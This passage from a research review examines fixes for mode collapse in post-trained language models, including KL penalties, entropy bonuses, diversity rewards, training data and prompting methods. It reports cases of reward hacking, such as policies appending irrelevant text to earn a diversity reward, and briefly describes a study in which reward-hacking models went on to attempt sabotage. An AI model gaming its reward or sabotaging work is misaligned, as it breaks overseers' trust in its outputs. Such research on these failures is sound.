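In January 2026 another group blamed the practice of maximising average reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a policy that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient. If p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, then for any two outcomes i and j

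d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j.

Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.4 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. The update signal is 0.18 for A and 0.06 for B. A's probability therefore grows faster than B's, although A is no better, and this widens the gap between their signals. This could explain the number test, where a run that happened to give more 2s early on might have ended up giving nothing else.

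The argument has two limits. First, the drift slows as wrong answers disappear, and the average update stops if only A and B are left, because both advantages are then zero. Second, the equation describes training without a KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable regardless of regularisation, but a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference split, and the exact solution shows where this pull balances the drift. The pull is weak at the low penalty weights common in practice, so their account may still describe many real runs.

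Their remedy, called inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. If outcomes A and B both have a reward of 1, and A appears six times in a group of eight and B twice, each A gets 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B gets 1/0.25 = 4. The stable policy then gives each outcome a probability proportional to its original reward. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.5 would settle at 67% and 33%. But a hundred poor answers with rewards of 0.1 each would together be ten times as common as one good answer with a reward of 1, so poor answers need rewards close to zero.

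The rule also works only if outcomes can repeat. Eight poems about a goldfish are eight different texts, each with a frequency of one in eight, so dividing by frequency would change nothing unless someone first sorted them into kinds.

Sinha and colleagues tested inverse probability scaling on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. GRPO and a rival method, FlowRL, both with an entropy bonus, put most of their probability on one region. Inverse probability scaling covered all four and reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 good regions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. They also report less collapse in language model reasoning tasks and in molecule generation. The claim that the method prevents collapse is "shown in one setting", and only for outcomes that a program can count.

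In an earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) also suspected that the update rule contributes to mode collapse. When they computed the advantage differently, their policy did not collapse, but they could not say clearly what it would converge to.

### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how varied a model's outputs were at each stage of training. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it with PPO against a reward model at β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries and compared their wording, their embeddings, and whether sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted one another.

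PPO made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning than supervised fine-tuning did, though a third measure of similarity showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the model was settling into a style. Best-of-16 with the same reward model did not make summaries of the same post more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't be the cause.

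Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety in their first tests of models trained to follow instructions. They suspect the measures are at fault, because they were designed for short texts and are sensitive to length. Their evidence of lost variety therefore comes from summaries.

They then trained policies at penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher weights gave less variety among summaries of the same post and generally worse summaries. Under the exact solution, higher weights should have increased variety by bringing the policy back toward the supervised model, which was more varied. PPO must not have reached the best policy, though the experiment does not show why.

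A follow-up, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), measured variety in next-token predictions separately from variety in whole responses. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently, so a developer who monitors only next-token entropy during training could miss a loss of variety in whole responses.

The claim that a KL penalty preserves variety in language models is graded "contradicted". Raising the penalty's weight reduced variety in the summaries, and outputs in the number test collapsed across a range of weights. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a high weight kept more of the good answers but also more of the bad ones.

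### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every possible text the same probability. With a bonus of weight c, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to exp(r/c). Two equally good answers therefore become equally likely even if one of them started at 90%, which a KL penalty toward the starting model cannot do. But a gap in reward has the same effect as it does under that penalty, so a gap of 0.5 still leads to 62% and 38% at c = 1, and to more than 99% and less than 1% at c = 0.1.

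The bonus also rewards nonsense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Suppose a handful of them are good answers that earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Under the best policy, good answers make up at least half of the output only if the bonus's weight, c, is below about 0.0009. At that weight, a reward gap of 0.1 between two good answers makes the better one about 10⁵⁰ times as likely as the other. So no weight keeps out the nonsense while preserving good answers that score slightly below the best. Real training stops long before this optimum, and a small bonus may still help during training.

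*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares a published entropy method with ordinary training and with the paper's own method, DQO, which rewards variety directly. The table gives results for Dolly, a set of general instructions, and for GSM8K mathematics problems. Variety here means the share of four-word sequences that are unique across ten responses.

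| Training | Dolly variety | Dolly reward | GSM8K variety | GSM8K solved in one try | GSM8K solved in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 0.32 | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 0.38 | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 0.42 | 76.3% | 91.2% |

On mathematics, the entropy bonus did not hurt performance and helped the model solve more problems within ten tries. On Dolly, it increased variety but lowered the reward. The researchers took the bonus weight from the original paper and did not tune it for these tasks, so a smaller weight might have done better on Dolly. In the grid test, an entropy bonus did not prevent collapse. The claim that an entropy bonus preserves variety is therefore rated "mixed".

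### Forward KL

The usual penalty averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead, and many researchers expect it to preserve variety because it penalises the policy heavily for dropping anything the reference model often says. Its best policy is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ),

where Λ is a constant, above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the first case from the earlier table, this gives about 91% and 9% at β = 0.1, where the usual penalty gives 99.3% and 0.7%. At β = 0.01 it still leaves the worse response about 1%. But equally rewarded answers keep their reference split, exactly as they do under the usual penalty.

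GRPO users may already have something close to forward KL, because of the swapped gradient that Shah and colleagues describe.

In the number test, forward KL alone preserved less variety than MARA did. In the chat test, MARA produced more distinct responses with forward KL (4.62) than with the usual penalty (4.14), but that gap could be due to chance. The evidence that forward KL preserves variety is also mixed. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* says in its updated abstract for ICLR 2026 that the choice of divergence affects the target distribution, but that both forward and reverse KL tend to concentrate it under common settings.

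### Paying for variety

A more direct remedy is to add a reward for responses that differ from one another. DQO samples several responses to a prompt, turns each into an embedding of length one, and computes the determinant of the matrix of their similarities. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical responses and 1 for unrelated ones. For larger groups, it is the squared volume that the embeddings span.

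The choice of diversity measure affects how varied the answers become. Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit, then asked it 100 times. After ordinary GRPO, it recommended Tokyo 97 times. With a reward for the average distance between responses, it recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times, because responses split between two distant clusters already have a large average distance. With a reward based on the determinant, it named 11 cities, although 45 of the answers were Budapest.

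In a small study with 18 prompts for ordinary tasks, human raters also found DQO's responses more varied than the baseline's on 17 prompts and equally varied on the other. The claim that diversity rewards increase variety counts as "shown in several settings" because of these ratings, the mathematics results and a second group's work, described below.

It is less certain whether DQO preserves quality. The reward score on Dolly comes from the same reward model used to train the policy, so it could miss reward hacking. The paper also gives two different scores, 5.92 and 6.56, for what appears to be the same DQO setting, which makes the small gain over the baseline's 5.65 hard to trust. Increasing variety further lowered the reward. Doubling the weight on variety raised Dolly variety from 0.69 to 0.82 and lowered the reward from 5.92 to 5.42. DQO also adds a constant to the matrix to keep the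 determinant from approaching zero. Cutting this constant to a tenth raised variety to 0.96 and lowered the reward from 6.56 to 3.44.

A policy can also hack a diversity reward. Chen and colleagues combined one with a main reward that depended only on a correct final answer on GSM8K. The policy learned to solve the problem first and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses differ without losing the main reward. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins and then went on to a multiple-choice question about powers of five.

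The researchers tried to stop this by reducing the diversity reward for responses that did not resemble the prompt. The policy then added text on a related subject. For example, after calculating how long Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it added a new problem about walking Bobby's dog. The hack disappeared when the researchers replaced the answer check with a reward model that scores the whole response, but this gives up the main advantage of a verifiable reward.

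MARA could in principle fail in the same way. Every added word makes a response less probable under the reference model, which raises its bonus as long as the response still counts as good. Inverse probability scaling should avoid this hack if it counts only final answers, because extra text doesn't change the answer.

### A quality gate for the diversity reward

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method with safeguards against such hacks. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction such as "You are role 1". A response receives a diversity reward equal to its distance from the most similar of the other five. It receives this reward only if a reward model scores it above a threshold derived from five responses the original model gave to the same prompt. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, switching to another language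 and mentioning the role. Without a role instruction, the model is supposed to answer normally.

The best evidence for the gate comes from ablations on Qwen3-8B. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most variety, but accuracy on standard benchmarks collapsed when the model used its roles. Adding the quality and diversity rewards together gave either a modest gain in variety or, at higher diversity weights, lower accuracy when the model used its roles. With the gate, the model kept its accuracy, and its responses were 77% further apart than those from role instructions without training. Without the language penalty, the policy in some cases mixed languages to earn the diversity reward.

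The headline comparison is less informative than it looks. On a set of open-ended chat prompts, MoDA raised the average distance between responses from 0.132 to 0.482, while the best competing method, DivPO, reached 0.274. The accompanying quality figure, which rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, is accuracy on seven standard benchmarks without role instructions. It does not measure the quality of the varied chat responses. Three other tests did score the varied responses themselves:

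| Test, Qwen3-8B | Variety before and after | Quality before and after |
|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench, no reasoning | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench, no reasoning | 0.144 → 0.547 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience, no reasoning | 0.155 → 0.176 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| NoveltyBench, with reasoning | 0.258 → 0.800 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench, with reasoning | 0.164 → 0.875 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience, with reasoning | 0.136 → 0.194 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

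Quality fell in five of the six rows. The drop was usually small, but it was large on NoveltyBench when the model reasoned before answering. The claim that a quality gate reduces hacking of a diversity reward is rated "shown in one setting", and the claim that diversity rewards leave quality intact is rated "mixed".

The gate can only be as reliable as its reward model, and this one favoured long answers. Another model, GLM-4-9B, learned during training to open its responses with needless phrases about answering "as a model", and its NoveltyBench quality fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Deleting those openings raised the score to 3.3, so the openings explain less than half of the loss.

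## Varied prompts against mode collapse

Advice to use diverse prompts against mode collapse can mean any of three things. Suppose a model writes nearly the same goldfish poem every time. Its developer could:

- train the model on a wider range of prompts, adding requests for sonnets, recipes and legal letters;
- keep the prompts but collect the training responses from more sources, so that several people or models write the goldfish poem;
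- leave the model alone and vary the request, for example by asking for the poem in the voice of a retired sailor.

Evidence for one of these methods is only weak evidence for the others. All three leave the training objective unchanged, unlike the KL penalties, entropy bonuses and diversity rewards in the previous section.

### How researchers measure variety

Most studies sample several responses to one prompt, turn each into an embedding and average the distances between all pairs. An average near 0 means the responses have much the same content.

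The Vendi score estimates how many different responses a sample effectively contains. It takes the matrix of similarities among K responses, divides it by K and finds the eigenvalues λ, which sum to one. The score is

exp( −Σ λ log λ ),

which is 1 if all the responses are identical and K if they are all unrelated.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a set of four poems consists of two pairs of copies, and the pairs have nothing in common. Two of the six comparisons give a distance of 0 and four give 1, so the average distance is 0.67. The average is also 0.67 for a set of four different poems in which every two have a similarity of one third. The Vendi score is 2.0 for the first set and 3.5 for the second.

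Older measures of variety count distinct words or word sequences, which can mislead. "A small orange fish dreamed of the sea" and "In its glass globe, the tiny golden swimmer longed for the ocean" share almost no words but express the same idea. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in both wording and meaning in stories by models from the open Olmo 3 family. From the base model (the model before post-training) to the final reasoning model, the word-level score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who tracked only words would have concluded that post-training had made the stories more varied. The word-level score also drops when a single story repeats itself, even if it differs from the other stories.

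Embeddings can also miss contradictions between answers. On questions about contested values, the final reasoning model's answers had similar embeddings but contradicted each other more often than they agreed, according to a model that checks whether one text follows from another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the reasoning model was expressing several points of view or was just inconsistent.

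All of these measures also give nonsense high scores, because sixteen gibberish responses differ greatly from one another. A good study therefore measures variety only among acceptable responses. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a response only if its quality is above 95% of the same model's average on that prompt with ordinary sampling.

### A wider range of training prompts

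The studies most relevant to training prompts mainly measured something other than output variety. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) compared two ways of enlarging the training data for a mathematics reward model, adding questions and adding solutions per question. For example, a set of 55,000 examples could contain all 11,000 questions with five solutions each, or an eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each. For the same amount of data, reward models trained on more questions were better at picking a correct solution out of 4 or 64 candidates.

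That is a good reason to collect many different prompts for a reward model, but a reward model's accuracy does not measure output variety, because the reward model does not generate text. A more accurate reward model could even make the policy's outputs less varied by consistently giving higher scores to the same kind of solution.

Hou and colleagues also trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. Benchmark scores rose early and then levelled off, although the reward kept rising. Sampling more responses to each prompt helped at first. Going from 4 to 16 responses per prompt raised the average score from 52.3% to 53.0% with a small reward model and from 53.5% to 53.6% with a larger one. Hou and colleagues did not measure how much each policy's answers to the same question varied.

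Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked at variety, and their results give little support to simply adding prompts. At ByteDance, they added five million new prompts to an original one million, and performance did not improve. On about 90% of the new prompts, the model's response scored higher than the reference answer, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high scores came from reward hacking.

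They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts and began training with mathematics and coding tasks. Human ratings rose from 64.4 to 67.6. The entropy of the responses was higher than in the baseline for creative writing and role play, but lower for mathematics and code. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made performance worse.

The gain in entropy on creative tasks came with a selected set of prompts, but the change in training order could also have contributed. Entropy during training is an imperfect measure of how much whole responses vary.

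Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that the model's stories became less varied in content as the number of supervised fine-tuning examples increased. More examples bring more prompts, but they also let the model fit the narrow style of the training responses more closely.

None of these studies changed only the range of training prompts and then measured the variety of the model's responses, so the claim that a wider range prevents mode collapse is untested.

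This claim is sometimes confused with a finding about safety training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) studied models that learned to hack their reward in coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, such as attempting sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps. More diverse safety training reduced this misbehaviour.

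In the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, varied prompts helped one kind of good behaviour carry over to more situations. Mode collapse is a loss of variety among the responses to a single prompt. A model that refused to sabotage code in every setting, using the same words each time, would succeed by their measure even though it had collapsed.

### A wider range of sources for the training responses

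Developers now often fine-tune on responses that other models wrote, and each of these teacher models may have a recognisable style. Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3 to study whether the range of teachers affects the variety of a model's responses. Olmo 3's developers published the model after each stage of training, along with the data.

The study followed three lines of 7-billion-parameter models that go back to the same base model:

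- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- Instruct went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from a broader mix of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and left out the reasoning.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in six versions with different rewards.

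Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and code. They removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a share of the base model's distance.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
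| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The broader mix seems to have preserved more variety during fine-tuning, but DPO then removed most of the difference. By the end, the line with two teachers had slightly more variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply a model loses variety, but not how much is left at the end. They still advise developers to draw on several teachers. That could help a developer who stops after supervised fine-tuning, but in their results the benefit did not last through the later stages.

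Some of the decline in variety was harmless, because the base model gives many different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, about three fifths of the decline remained in mathematics and more than four fifths on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than a tenth remained. In creative writing, where no answer is wrong, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the trained models. A judge model still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

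Low variety also limits how much models gain in mathematics from sampling many answers and taking the most frequent, a common way to use extra computing power. On GSM8K this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, since Think's 16 answers were nearly always the same. Think was also already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. On TruthfulQA, taking the most frequent answer made nearly every model less accurate, because the models tended to converge on the misconception the question was designed to test.

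### What the Olmo comparison cannot separate

The largest problem is that Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think rather than the base model, after Think's own fine-tuning had already removed 62% of the variety. Instruct's 38% loss is what remained after a second round of training restored some of that variety. The broader data may well have caused the recovery, but further training on any different data might have done the same. Nobody knows what the broader data would have done to the base model.

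The data differed in other ways besides the number of sources. Only one set contained long reasoning, and Instruct's set included examples of calling software tools. The teachers came from different developers, and some may write more uniformly than others. The preference data for DPO also differed. Each line is a single training run at one model size.

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but this does not show that supervised fine-tuning and DPO cause most mode collapse, or that reinforcement learning alone could produce a good assistant that is still varied. The RL-Zero models had barely improved on the base model, so they had little chance to lose variety. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 80% for Instruct. In creative writing, a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about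 half the time.

The kind of reward made some difference. The version trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the variety, and a version trained on code kept 88%.

These confounds leave the claim that more teachers prevent mode collapse "untested". Olmo 3's developers did not design the lines as an experiment, although the model was a reasonable place to look for such an effect.

### Controlling the variety of the data directly

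Springer and colleagues ran a cleaner test of a related claim. They built training sets of about 200,000 topic-labelled short stories each, with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set, sampled new stories and used a judge model to label their topics.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the new stories covered a wider range of topics when the training stories did. The same happened when the number of character types was varied from 8 to 23. This shows, in one setting, that more varied training responses lead to more varied output. The result concerns the content of the responses, so using ten teachers would not help if they all wrote similar stories.

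It can be hard to make fine-tuning data as varied as the text a model read in pretraining. Springer and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, Apple and Johannes Kepler University, therefore developed annotation-anchored training, which tries to keep the variety from pretraining however narrow the later data is. It works as follows:

1. Before pretraining, another language model reads each chunk of text and writes short tags for it, such as its topic, location and characters.
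2. The new model trains on the tags followed by the text, so it learns which tags are likely in a given context and how to write text that fits them.
3. In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt, tags for the response and the response itself. The loss leaves out the tags, so training teaches the model how to write a good response on a given theme without directly teaching it which theme to choose.
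4. In use, the model writes its own tags, then a response that follows from them. The user sees only the response.

The table shows the variety of stories that begin "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story on eight attributes, such as genre and location, and the score is the average entropy of the labels.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
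| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, without writing tags in use | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At the largest size, the method closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model, compared with about 73% at the smallest size and 56% at the middle one. Accuracy on general benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning, and the stories were more varied at the same judged quality.

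The last row shows that the model has to write the tags to benefit from them. Annotated pretraining mattered too. When Springer and colleagues used the tags only in fine-tuning, variety stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. A developer therefore cannot use this method with somebody else's pretrained model, and has to pay for tagging the text when pretraining their own.

The claim that annotation-anchored training preserves variety is "shown in one setting". The experiments used small models and only supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the benefit would survive DPO, which removed a lot of variety from Instruct.

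### Can an instruction bring back another point of view?

Varying the prompt works only if the model can still follow the new prompt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested what happens to this ability when training favours one side of a disagreement.

The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to prefer one side and then asked new questions in two ways. One prompt gave no hint about which side to take. The other described one of the values and told the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model could take either side when told to.

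After supervised fine-tuning on a small part of the data, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 all chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. The same happened with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and with reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse. The models ignored these instructions even on questions about work and family, which the training data didn't cover. When they answered in their own words, the problem appeared later in training.

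In most cases the models no longer recognised which answer matched the value in the instruction. Dierking and colleagues then trained the worst-affected Llama models to say which of two answers expressed a given value. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept the default they had learned. The training prompts were worded much like the instructions, so part of the improvement may reflect practice with similar wording.

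The training was deliberately one-sided, and commercial models learn from a much broader mix. The experiment still shows a weakness in tests of variety that use only a neutral prompt. Two models can give equally uniform answers by default even when only one of them can produce the alternatives on request.

### Temperature and personas

Raising the sampling temperature T is the simplest change a user can make. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a higher T makes unlikely tokens more common. But if a model names Tokyo 99.9% of the time and one other city 0.1%, at a temperature of 1.5 it still names Tokyo about 99% of the time.

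Raising the temperature affects every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, and at the normal temperature each has a 0.1% chance of being sampled badly. About 18% of responses would then contain a bad token. At a temperature of 1.5, the chance per token rises to 1%, and about 87% of responses would contain one. A higher temperature can therefore damage the text well before it brings in new ideas.

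Springer and colleagues saw this trade-off between quality and variety in stories sampled at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. For models with ordinary fine-tuning, a higher temperature lowered the judged quality, and beyond a certain point it added no variety. In the Olmo 3 study, lowering the base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its variety by only 11%, compared with the 62% that fine-tuning removed from Think. The evidence contradicts the claim that a higher temperature restores variety without lowering quality. Some providers also do not let users change the temperature when a model reasons before answering.

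Telling the model to answer as a persona drawn at random from a long list, such as a nurse or a chess champion, changes the content of the request. This can shift a whole response without disturbing individual tokens. Geng and colleagues found that personas worked better on open-ended chat than putting a random string of characters in the prompt and telling the model to let it inform the response. This may be because a persona suggests a different subject or attitude, which a string such as "aYn67" does not. Both methods did worse there than asking for a list.

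### Asking for several answers at once

If a user asks for ten different goldfish poems in one conversation, the model can avoid repeating the earlier ones because they are in its context, which they aren't if the user asks for each poem in a separate conversation.

Springer and colleagues tested public Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Asking for several stories together increased variety, generally more than having the model brainstorm an idea before writing. But the stories were still much less varied than those from the corresponding base models. When stories were requested separately, larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, although larger base models wrote more varied ones. Asking for several stories together stopped this decline in Llama but not in Qwen.

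The claim that asking a model for several answers at once increases variety is graded "shown in one setting." Springer and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both found a benefit, but their evidence relies on judge models and embeddings.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces mode collapse to the people who rate responses, who tend to prefer familiar text. It calls this typicality bias and reports evidence of it in preference datasets. If training has taught a model to give the most typical answer, a request for one joke will usually produce the same joke. A verbalized sampling prompt asks for several responses and the probability of each, so that the model has to describe a range of possibilities.

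Independent tests suggest that much of the benefit comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models questions with many correct answers and measured what percentage of those answers they produced. The table compares an ordinary request for all the answers with one that also asks for probabilities. The last row is for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

| Request | Llama 8B, 20 answers | Llama 8B, 100 answers | GPT-4o, 20 answers | GPT-4o, 100 answers |
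|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, in the user's prompt | 66.7 | 92.4 | 67.2 | 92.8 |
| With probabilities, in the user's prompt | 66.7 | 93.8 | 62.3 | 87.2 |
| All answers, in the system prompt | 55.3 | 83.0 | 54.8 | 76.3 |
| With probabilities, in the system prompt | 60.3 | 89.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |

The original prompt did worse than the ordinary request in every column. Adding the probabilities to the system prompt helped both models, so the probabilities were not always the problem. Placing the whole request in the user's prompt usually mattered more than the probabilities did.

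Geng and colleagues also found that a plain list often beat verbalized sampling and the other existing methods they tried, contrary to the results of Zhang and colleagues. They suspect the results differ because they tuned the number of answers in each list and sampled up to 512 responses to a prompt, while earlier work had typically sampled between 8 and 32. The evidence that verbalized sampling gives more variety than a plain list is therefore mixed.

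A team that already asks for lists has little reason to switch unless its own tests show a benefit. Neither kind of list brings out all the variety a model can produce. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of post-trained models with the original pretrained layers. Given the same verbalized sampling prompt, the restored models gave more varied answers than the ordinary post-trained models and kept high precision.

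### Letting dice choose the plan

Lists have a limit of their own. After enough entries the model starts to repeat itself or the quality drops, and a fresh list in a new conversation tends to begin with the same ideas. Geng and colleagues designed Gacha Decoding to get around this. The method takes its name from machines that dispense random toys, and it works as follows:

1. The model names the main decisions that will shape the response. For a story about a dog, these might include the setting, the dog's role and the narrator.
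2. For the first decision, the model lists several plausible options, and a random number generator picks one.
3. The model lists options for the next decision in the light of the choices so far. A story set in ancient Rome might offer gladiators or a plot in the senate, which would be unlikely to appear in a general list of ideas for dog stories.
4. When all the decisions are made, the model proposes a few complete plans. The generator picks one, and the model writes the response.

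Even five decisions with four options each give 1,024 possible paths. The random number generator supplies the randomness, so the model does not need to be unpredictable. The gains in variety persisted even when the model always chose its most probable token.

Geng and colleagues tested open-weight models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on open-ended chat, fiction and descriptions for an image generator. On chat, with 256 responses per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, Gacha's variety score was 7.1 times that of ordinary sampling, counting only responses that met the quality threshold. The table converts their other chat results for this model into the number of Gacha responses that were as varied as 256 from each older method.

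| Older method, 256 responses | Gacha responses needed |
|---|---|
| Plain list | about 55 |
| Personas | about 23 |
| Verbalized sampling | about 12 |
| Random strings | about 7 |

Gacha Decoding also produced kinds of responses that the other methods never did. When asked for a horror story about an apartment in Singapore, Claude wrote several in the second person with Gacha Decoding, but always used the third person with the other methods. Models that were better at following instructions gained more from Gacha Decoding, although their ordinary responses were often less varied.

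The table counts responses, but each Gacha response takes more computation. A plan with five decisions takes the model eight steps, from naming the decisions to writing the text, while one request for a list can return many responses. For a developer on a budget, a fair comparison would give each method the same amount of computation. The scores also depend on embeddings and judge models, and no other group has yet repeated the experiment. The claim that Gacha Decoding increases variety without lowering quality is "shown in one setting".

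### Is changing the prompt enough?

Karouzos and colleagues write that mode collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, without changing how the model is trained. Their own evidence for this comes from one intervention, in which they made the Think models answer without reasoning to see whether the reasoning made the answers so similar. They did not try lists, personas or random plans.

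They report that skipping the reasoning did not recover variety and made little difference on most tasks. But their figures for summaries look different. The table gives the average embedding distance between summaries and how often a judge model preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

| Summaries of | Base, distance | Think, distance | Think without reasoning, distance | Think, preferred | Think without reasoning, preferred |
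|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

Variety roughly doubled on all three, and on Reddit posts it came close to the base model's. The summaries also became much worse, so much of the added variety may come from bad summaries. Skipping the reasoning is not a useful remedy, but the result shows that a change at inference can greatly affect variety.

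The experiments by Springer and colleagues support the claim better, because they included prompts meant to produce variety, and the outputs were still less varied than those of the base models. Gacha Decoding might do better, but Geng and colleagues compared it with other ways of using the same post-trained models, so their comparison doesn't show how close it comes to a base model's variety.

For many purposes that gap does not matter. Someone who wants twenty different slogans can ask for forty and discard the weak ones. The gap does matter for a product in which each user asks for one bedtime story, because the stories vary within a list but every user might still see the same first entry. The developer then has to generate a hidden list and choose from it at random, or use a method such as Gacha Decoding that makes new random choices for each request.

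Changing the prompt is least likely to be enough when training has removed the model's ability to write what the prompt asks for. A developer can check for this by asking for a few responses that the model never gives by default, such as a story with an unhappy ending or the case for an unpopular policy. If the model writes them well, a better prompt may be enough. If it keeps returning to its usual answer, the developer will probably have to change the training.

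## How surveys and tutorials word these claims

Most developers learn about a fix from a survey, a course page or the background section of another paper, where the claim may be worded more strongly than in the study that tested the fix.

This section compares nine such passages, most of them from 2025 or 2026, with the research behind them. Three passages on ensembles come from the ApX Machine Learning course page *Addressing Reward Hacking*, the online tutorial *Mitigations for Reward Hacking*, and a slide from Lambert's ninth lecture, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. The passage on rubrics comes from the survey by Wang and colleagues. Two on sycophancy come from Cheng's *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) and the survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025). The last three, on mode collapse, come from *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025),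 *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), and an appendix by Juneja and colleagues.

The sample is not representative, so it can't show how common such errors are. The tutorials appear only as examples of wording, never as evidence that a fix works. Each passage gets one of four verdicts:

- Faithful: the wording matches what the research found.
- Scope dropped: the research found the effect under certain conditions, and the passage states it generally.
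- Caveat dropped: the research reports an important limit that the passage omits.
- Unsupported: the cited work does not show the effect, or the passage cites nothing and the closest research does not show it either.

| Passage | Wording | Work cited | What the research found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Addressing Reward Hacking* | An ensemble "makes it significantly harder for the policy to find a loophole" | None; the closest studies are by Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues | Ensembles reduced overoptimization, but hacks that all members rewarded survived | Caveat dropped |
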